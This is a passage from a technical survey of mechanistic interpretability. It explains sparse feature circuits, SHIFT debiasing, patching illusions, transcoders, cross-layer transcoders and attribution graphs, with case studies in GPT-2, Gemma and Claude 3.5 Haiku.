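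Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. This is consistent with the earlier result, which is an average over four kinds of sentence, but agreement across a relative clause evidently takes more nodes than average. The two pathways are a plausible account of the strongest nodes, but a circuit that explained most of this behaviour would be larger than the one the researchers labelled.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

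A circuit that only partly explains a model's behavior can still be useful. Marks and colleagues showed this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for stopping a classifier from relying on the wrong information. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could score perfectly in training by detecting gender alone.

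They then found the circuit behind the classifier's answers, estimating the effect of setting each node to zero because they had no paired prompts. The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers read the text that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the final classification layer on the same biased data.

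The table shows their results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets right least often.

| Method | Profession, Pythia-70M | Gender, Pythia-70M | Worst group, Pythia-70M | Worst group, Gemma 2 |
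|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Removing random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Removing coordinates, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Classifier based on chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

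The original classifier was much better at detecting gender than profession. SHIFT nearly reversed this, and with retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT never used that data. The researchers had planned to try the same procedure with coordinates, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the coordinates most responsible for detecting gender. Removing these worked poorly because they also carried information about profession.

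In Gemma 2, SHIFT without retraining did worse than the keyword classifier, which uses only a biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". Removing the features had made SHIFT's classifier worse at recognising professions. Retraining fixed this without making it rely on gender again.

These results are good evidence that the labels correctly describe what the features do in this classifier. They don't test the edges between features, because SHIFT uses only the list of important features. The method also requires a person to recognise the unwanted signal, which is easier for gender than for many other spurious cues.

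### When a patch opens an unused pathway

Changing a feature means changing an activation along one direction and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that such a patch can make a model behave as if a concept had changed, even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that turns a number $x$ into

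$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output $y$ always equals $x$, and only the third unit passes the input through to it. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run on 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should, and patching either of the others leaves it at 1. Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along $v$ means moving the hidden vector in that direction until it has the same component along $v$ as the vector from the other run:

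$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1,0,1) + \big[(4,0,4)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The first unit supplies the difference between the two runs, and the patch writes half of it into the second unit, which never changes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second unit's direction dormant. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that $v$ carries the input.

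A direction in an MLP block's neurons can have a disconnected part, which has no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP block on the John and Mary task, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in its neurons that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching that direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole block increased the logit difference by 8%, the opposite of the expected effect.

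The same search in the residual stream gave a much more convincing result. Patching the direction it found reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference. The reduction was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't affect the name movers' queries. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction, as expected from the known circuit.

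The effect may also explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing finds little sign that the fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to changing the block's neurons along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the change had almost no effect. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

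Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their group had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard these directions as real facts about how a network represents information. They mainly argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because the third unit in the example above fails it, even though everyone agrees that unit is the right answer. The output is unaffected by the first unit, and also by any change in which the second and third units cancel, such as (0, −1, 2). Removing all such components from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

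Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The patch in layer 8 changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with success rates of around 85% they had seen in other work, so they interpret the result as a failure to find anything. They also object that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which risks overfitting. This objection doesn't apply to the John and Mary experiment, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

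The toy calculation shows that a patch isn't necessarily an illusion just because it loses its effect when the disconnected part is removed. But it doesn't explain why patching the whole block in GPT-2 had the opposite effect from patching one direction in it. The block might contain two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, partly because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about the order of names, so a successful patch along a fitted direction is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which every later layer reads, and checking which components write to a direction and which read it.

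SAE features are probably less prone to this problem because SAE training, unlike distributed alignment search, does not look for directions that change the output. Marks and colleagues also trained their SAEs on what each MLP block writes to the residual stream, after the projection has discarded the disconnected dimensions. But changing one feature while holding the others fixed can still produce an activation that the model would never produce on its own.

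### Larger models and unplanned behaviours

Marks and colleagues' method needs three SAEs per layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers. Together, the SAEs often have more parameters than the model. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) used only four SAEs, spaced about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and chose the features with a learned mask.

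They left out the error nodes as well, because error nodes make bad SAEs look good. The worse an SAE is, the more information its error contains, and the fewer nodes a circuit needs. If the SAEs had learned nothing, their errors would contain all the information, and a circuit of one uninterpretable node per SAE would be perfectly faithful. With only four SAEs, the reconstruction errors did not build up enough to ruin the model's performance.

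One of the resulting circuits reached a faithfulness of 95% with fewer than 20 features. In another task, the model had to predict what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary. If the name is not a key in the dictionary, the right answer is an error message beginning with "Traceback". On this task, the learned masks gave much more faithful circuits than integrated gradients, which never recovered half of the performance.

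The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens. If the requested name has appeared before, the model gives the matching value, and otherwise it predicts an error. But these features respond to any repetition, including a name that appears as a value instead of a key. Caples and colleagues therefore reversed a dictionary to list "Ethan" under the key 18, and asked the model for the entry under "Ethan". The correct output was an error message starting with "Traceback", but the model gave that word only an 8% probability and gave 66% to "1", the first digit of 18. They had used the circuit to predict a mistake in the full model. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a faithfulness score, although it is a single example.

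Because the circuits use so few SAEs, they show which information the model needs at four points, but not how or when it computes that information. This made the John and Mary task a poor fit. The important computation happens in the attention heads between the SAEs, and each possible answer needs its own feature at all four points just to pass the name along, so the circuits became large and hard to analyse.

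Marks and colleagues also applied their method to behaviours they had not chosen themselves. They grouped passages from a large text collection into thousands of clusters, using measures such as how similarly each next-word prediction would change the model's weights in training, and computed a circuit for each cluster. One cluster consisted of numbered sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2". Its circuit combined features that count upwards in general with narrower ones that detect a pattern like "A3 … A" and copy the 3, which the counting features then turn into a 4. This seemingly single behaviour therefore involved at least two mechanisms. The researchers described only a few such examples and said that how to evaluate the clusters and circuits was an open problem.

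A small independent replication on GPT-2 small had a negative result. It applied a simple gradient version of the method to five individual prompts and checked whether the feature with the largest effect on each prediction explained it. The feature did so for only two prompts, "Copyright (C", where it promoted closing brackets, and "To be or not to be, that is the", where it promoted "question". Even for these two, the earlier features feeding into that feature did not help explain the prediction. Two of the three strongest had no clear meaning, and the third, which was the same for both prompts, seemed to represent casual exclamations. Five prompts are too few to show how often the method fails, and Marks and colleagues had averaged over many prompts and used a more accurate estimate. But the replication tested whether a circuit explains a particular answer, which high average faithfulness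 does not guarantee. Its author concluded that SAEs trained separately at each point in the model give only local approximations, and that working explanations probably need features that span several layers.

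## Replacement models and attribution graphs, 2024 to 2025

When an MLP block lies between two SAE features, a link measured between them holds only for the input it was measured on. The block's neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is active. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\ p + q - 3)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the activations of two earlier features, and a later feature copies the neuron. If $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, a small change in $p$ does nothing. If $p = 1$ and $q = 5$, each unit of $p$ adds one unit to the later feature. Averaging the effect of $p$ over these two inputs gives 0.5, which is wrong for both.

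From 2024, researchers replaced the MLP blocks with networks of features that have fixed weights between them. They traced a graph through this replacement model, then used patching to check the graph against the original model.

### Imitating an MLP block

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a network called a transcoder. An SAE tries to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP block and tries to reproduce the block's output:

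$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output. The training loss has the same two parts as an SAE's:

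$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

With a transcoder for every layer, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If the dot product is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, feature $i$ adds 2 to the input of feature $j$. On a prompt where feature $i$ has an activation of 1, it adds 0.5. The weight of 0.5 stays the same on every prompt. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature instead of on the connection between two features. If an attention head carries the information from another token, the contribution also depends on the head's attention weight, which varies between prompts.

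Fixed weights let researchers study what a feature responds to in general. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, a researcher can list every feature with a large weight into the later one, and can do the same calculation for token embeddings. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

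Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by explaining features without looking at any text that activated them. They traced one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small to a semicolon at the current token and, before it, an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text that activated it most strongly, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

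They also returned to the greater-than task with years in GPT-2 small. In the layer 10 MLP block, some transcoder features fired on years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years after it. Keeping only a few features preserved more of the model's performance than keeping the same number of neurons. But adding the 24th feature made performance fall sharply, apparently because this feature raised the logits of all years about equally.

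The transcoders did not seem to sacrifice interpretability or accuracy. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each network, the researchers could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. When they replaced one MLP block's output with the output of either network in three models, transcoders damaged the predictions no more than SAEs with a similar number of active features. The comparison slightly favoured transcoders, because the researchers had tuned the learning rate for them. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports an even better trade-off between interpretability and accuracy from a "skip transcoder", which adds a direct linear path from input to output.

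### Features that write to many layers

Separate transcoders for each layer tend to produce long, repetitive graphs. In the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct answer is "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each in a different layer. One possible reason is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so later layers have to repeat old information to keep it from being drowned out.

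In March 2025, "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" presented a method based on the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single early feature can replace a chain of features across layers. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

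Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP block. The CLT computes its feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and its reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. To reconstruct the MLP output of layer 3, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) adds up the contributions of features from layers 1, 2 and 3. Each feature therefore needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to.

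Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first is the reconstruction error over all layers. In the second, $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants chosen by the researchers. The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. An input of 0.1 gives about 0.1, but raising the input from 2 to 4 only raises the output from 0.96 to 0.999. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, which makes the penalty close to a count of active features. Including the decoder length prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the CLT's activations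 and enlarging its decoder vectors.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest CLT for the research model averaged 88 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7%. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra decoders. They estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. Even so, with the same amount of training compute, CLTs performed as well as per-layer transcoders or better.

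### From a replacement model to a graph

A replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs, while its attention layers work as usual. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs, so errors build up. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The researchers made the test fairly hard by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. CLTs did better on this test than both per-layer transcoders and a baseline that keeps only the most active neurons.

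A copy that so often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining a particular one. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

1. They add back the reconstruction errors, meaning the difference between each MLP block's real output on this prompt and the CLT's version of it. These errors are constants.
2. They freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at the values they had in the original model.

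The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt because its error terms supply whatever the features miss. The matching output is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which is exact at that point but can be wrong elsewhere.

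An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

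The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a change at layer $\ell$ to the target's input. Suppose a feature in layer 2 has an activation of 4 and writes to layers 2, 3 and 4, and the target is a feature in layer 5. If those writes add 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to the target's input for each unit of activation, the weight is their sum, 0.5, and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied.

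One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, which presents an open-source version of the method, that these edges measure exact effects, whereas ordinary attribution patching uses gradients to estimate them. The effects are exact only for the local replacement model, where the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own thresholds. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders and limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

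Building an attribution graph also requires no corrupted input. The graph divides up each feature's whole input, whereas activation patching from a matched prompt finds what distinguishes the two prompts. The graph therefore includes features that any similar prompt would activate, such as one that activates on maths problems. Researchers often leave these features out of their diagrams, although they may be necessary for the model's answer.

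### Keeping the influential nodes

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

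Suppose an output token receives 0.75 of its input from feature $F$ and 0.25 from feature $G$, and $F$ receives 0.4 of its input from $G$. The influence of $G$ on the output is then 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.55, more than twice the weight of its direct edge. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt, which asked for an acronym, it left 55 nodes.

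People then label the features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every case, so their simple published diagrams depend partly on their own judgement. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest example is Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could test them all and see when each feature was active. A feature that depends on the sum shows up as diagonal stripes on a grid of the two numbers, and one that depends on their last digits shows up as a regular pattern of points.

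The graph has separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit:

- **Rough size:** some features respond to a first number around 30 and others to a second number around 59. They feed features for combinations of approximate sizes, which in turn feed a feature for sums near 92. A second path does something similar with more precise values.
- **Last digit:** one feature responds to a first number ending in 6 and another to a second number ending in 9. Both feed a feature for the combination of 6 and 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5.

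The paths meet just before the output. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and features for sums ending in 95 promote that answer.

The intermediate features for combinations work like entries in a lookup table. They are needed because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Write $f(x,y)$ for this total when the numbers are $x$ and $y$. Since each number contributes separately,

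$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that only adds a contribution from each number and fires above a threshold can't do this. The contributions for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both of the first pair are above the threshold, at least one of the second pair must be too. The model therefore needs an extra step, which the lookup features provide.

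To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the feature for either last digit shut down the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including the feature for sums near 92. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92, so adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both answers. The results are good evidence for two largely separate paths, but they don't show exactly what the last-digit path computes when one of its inputs is missing.

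The example also shows that labels can be unreliable. The researchers first labeled the feature for 6 and 9 using ordinary text alone, and mistook it for a feature for sums ending in 5. They corrected the label only after testing the feature on all 10,000 sums.

An attribution graph for 36 + 59 does not show how Haiku adds in general. The weights between features can help show this because they are the same for every prompt. Among features active on addition problems, the researchers found that most connections made sense. For instance, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

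The weights are much harder to read outside a narrow domain. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. The researchers call this interference. They tried to filter it out by multiplying the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active $i$ tends to be when $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

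If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is zero, however large the original was. This adjustment made many more of the strongest connections interpretable. But it also hides inhibition, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together.

Attribution graphs may also miss the overall structure of the model's number representations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A joint review by several interpretability groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, notes that attribution graphs show lookup features instead. It suggests that transcoders can break up such geometric structures. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary, since the helix account starts from how the model represents numbers and the graph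 account starts from the steps it takes.

### Patching as the test

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph shows one path to this answer from the name and a parallel path from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path, as expected of parallel paths.

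A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so a researcher who changes one can count part of its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes one unit to layer 2 and one unit to layer 3, and that in the original model, layer 3 writes its unit in response to layer 2's. If the researcher adds a unit at layer 2 and lets the model run, layer 3 will add its own unit. Adding the feature's second unit by hand would then put two units at layer 3 instead of one.

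Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. They choose a range of layers and a new value for the feature. In each layer of the range, they take the saved MLP output, adjust it by the change in what the feature writes there, and hold it fixed.
3. They let the MLP blocks after the range recompute, with the attention weights still frozen, and measure the later features and the output.

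The choice of range affects what the test can show. Suppose the graph contains a chain from feature $A$ to $B$ to $C$ to the answer. Suppressing $A$ will almost certainly reduce $B$, because the experiment uses the same frozen linear connections that the researchers used to calculate the edge between them. It is more informative to check whether $C$ and the answer also change. If $C$ lies inside the range, the fixed MLP outputs can block the effect of $B$ on it. For this reason, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

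An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features layer by layer within the range, so it includes these knock-on effects. But it repeatedly converts activations into features and back, so errors can accumulate.

To suppress a feature, the researchers usually multiply its activation by −1 instead of setting it to zero. They found that setting it to zero often didn't change the answer, probably because the features they patch carry only part of the mechanism. Suppose a concept adds 10 to a later feature, 6 through the features in a supernode and 4 through error nodes or omitted features. Setting the supernode to zero leaves 4, which may be enough to keep the later feature active. Multiplying the supernode by −1 gives −6 + 4 = −2, which switches the later feature off.

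Some supernodes needed even stronger suppression. In the acronym example, suppressing one had little effect at −1 but a visible effect at −5, and Hanna and colleagues used −4 in one demonstration. Feature activations are never negative in normal use, so these experiments can push the model into unfamiliar states, as in the earlier experiments with the code-error feature. For each supernode in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues also ended the layer range at whichever layer most reduced the answer's logit. The tests are therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

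### How closely the copy follows the model

The 50% match is a demanding measure, because an error anywhere in the replacement model can change its answer. Two other scores measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features instead of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- **Graph completeness** is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or embeddings, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. Unlike the completeness score for circuits described earlier, higher is better.
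- **The replacement score** is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features, with no error node on the way.

In one example, the 18-layer model should complete the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT graph for this prompt had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Shorter paths probably explain much of the difference in replacement scores. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, 64% of the influence over two steps passes only through features, but over four steps only 41% does. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Each of these results comes from a single prompt, but CLTs also had better average scores across 260 prompts.

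Other groups have obtained similar results on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In the joint review, CLTs for GPT-2 generally beat per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary transcoders but did not improve replacement scores.

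The same review shows that a more accurate copy does not necessarily give a better graph. Training one replacement model further to match GPT-2's predictions reduced the KL divergence between the two models from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

None of these scores measures whether the features interact as they do in the original model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to ablate every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, and recorded how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. However, the measure ignores whether an effect is positive or negative,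 and part of the agreement may be automatic, because constrained patching nearly guarantees the direct effects.

A feature's influence in the graph also predicted how much ablating the feature would change the output. It was a better predictor than the feature's direct edge to the output, and a much better one than its activation.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same small change to the original model and to the local replacement model, and measured how the change spread. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the original model's response. Two responses of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would differ by exactly this much, so the local replacement model's error was mostly in the direction of the response, not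 its size.

The errors grew with each layer. The direction of the predicted change worsened gradually, but its size could be far off, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the rescaling factors causes this, because in the original model these factors limit how much a change can grow. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but predict effects many layers away poorly. This matters most for long chains of features, which are often the most interesting part of a graph.

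### Skipped steps

The short paths in CLT graphs make them easier to read but can also make them wrong. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, the CLT has left out part of the mechanism.

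*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a tiny network whose mechanism is known. The network computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. An earlier account of the work describes a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features never activated. Its first-layer features responded to particular combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this CLT would therefore show the network's two-step computation as a single step.

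The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. If a feature already writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing another of length 1 to a second layer increases the combined length only to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Using a separate feature for the second layer would double the penalty. Once tanh has levelled off, the extra vector adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The researchers found signs of the same tendency in real models. Their CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2, features in the first two layers made nearly all the direct contributions to the answer. This evidence is ambiguous, because a CLT that correctly merges a chain of seven Copenhagen features into one would also shift activity towards the early layers. The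 result in the tiny network is unambiguous, because removing the second-layer neuron leaves the network unable to produce the answer.

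## What attribution graphs found and missed, 2025 to 2026

Even when a transcoder skips steps, its graph can still identify features that matter, provided researchers check them in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the CLT with 30 million features. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any intervention's effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

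### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, Dallas features activate Texas features, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and together these activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas features to Austin features.

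Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and Haiku named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features that promote capitals left the Texas features largely unchanged, and Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer, as in the swap tests of Geiger and colleagues. Swapping in a place that is not a US state sometimes required activating the new features more strongly. The experiments show that the answer can depend on the Texas features, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes.

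### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The researchers expected Haiku, which writes one word at a time, to write the second line of a rhyming couplet without planning its ending and choose a rhyming word only when it got there. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku wrote any of the second line. To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

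The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features fed into features that are active just before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

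That figure measures how well an imposed plan controls the line, not how often Haiku makes a plan itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some planned words.

### Declining to answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. The graph suggests that declining is the default. Some features are active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and these activate a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

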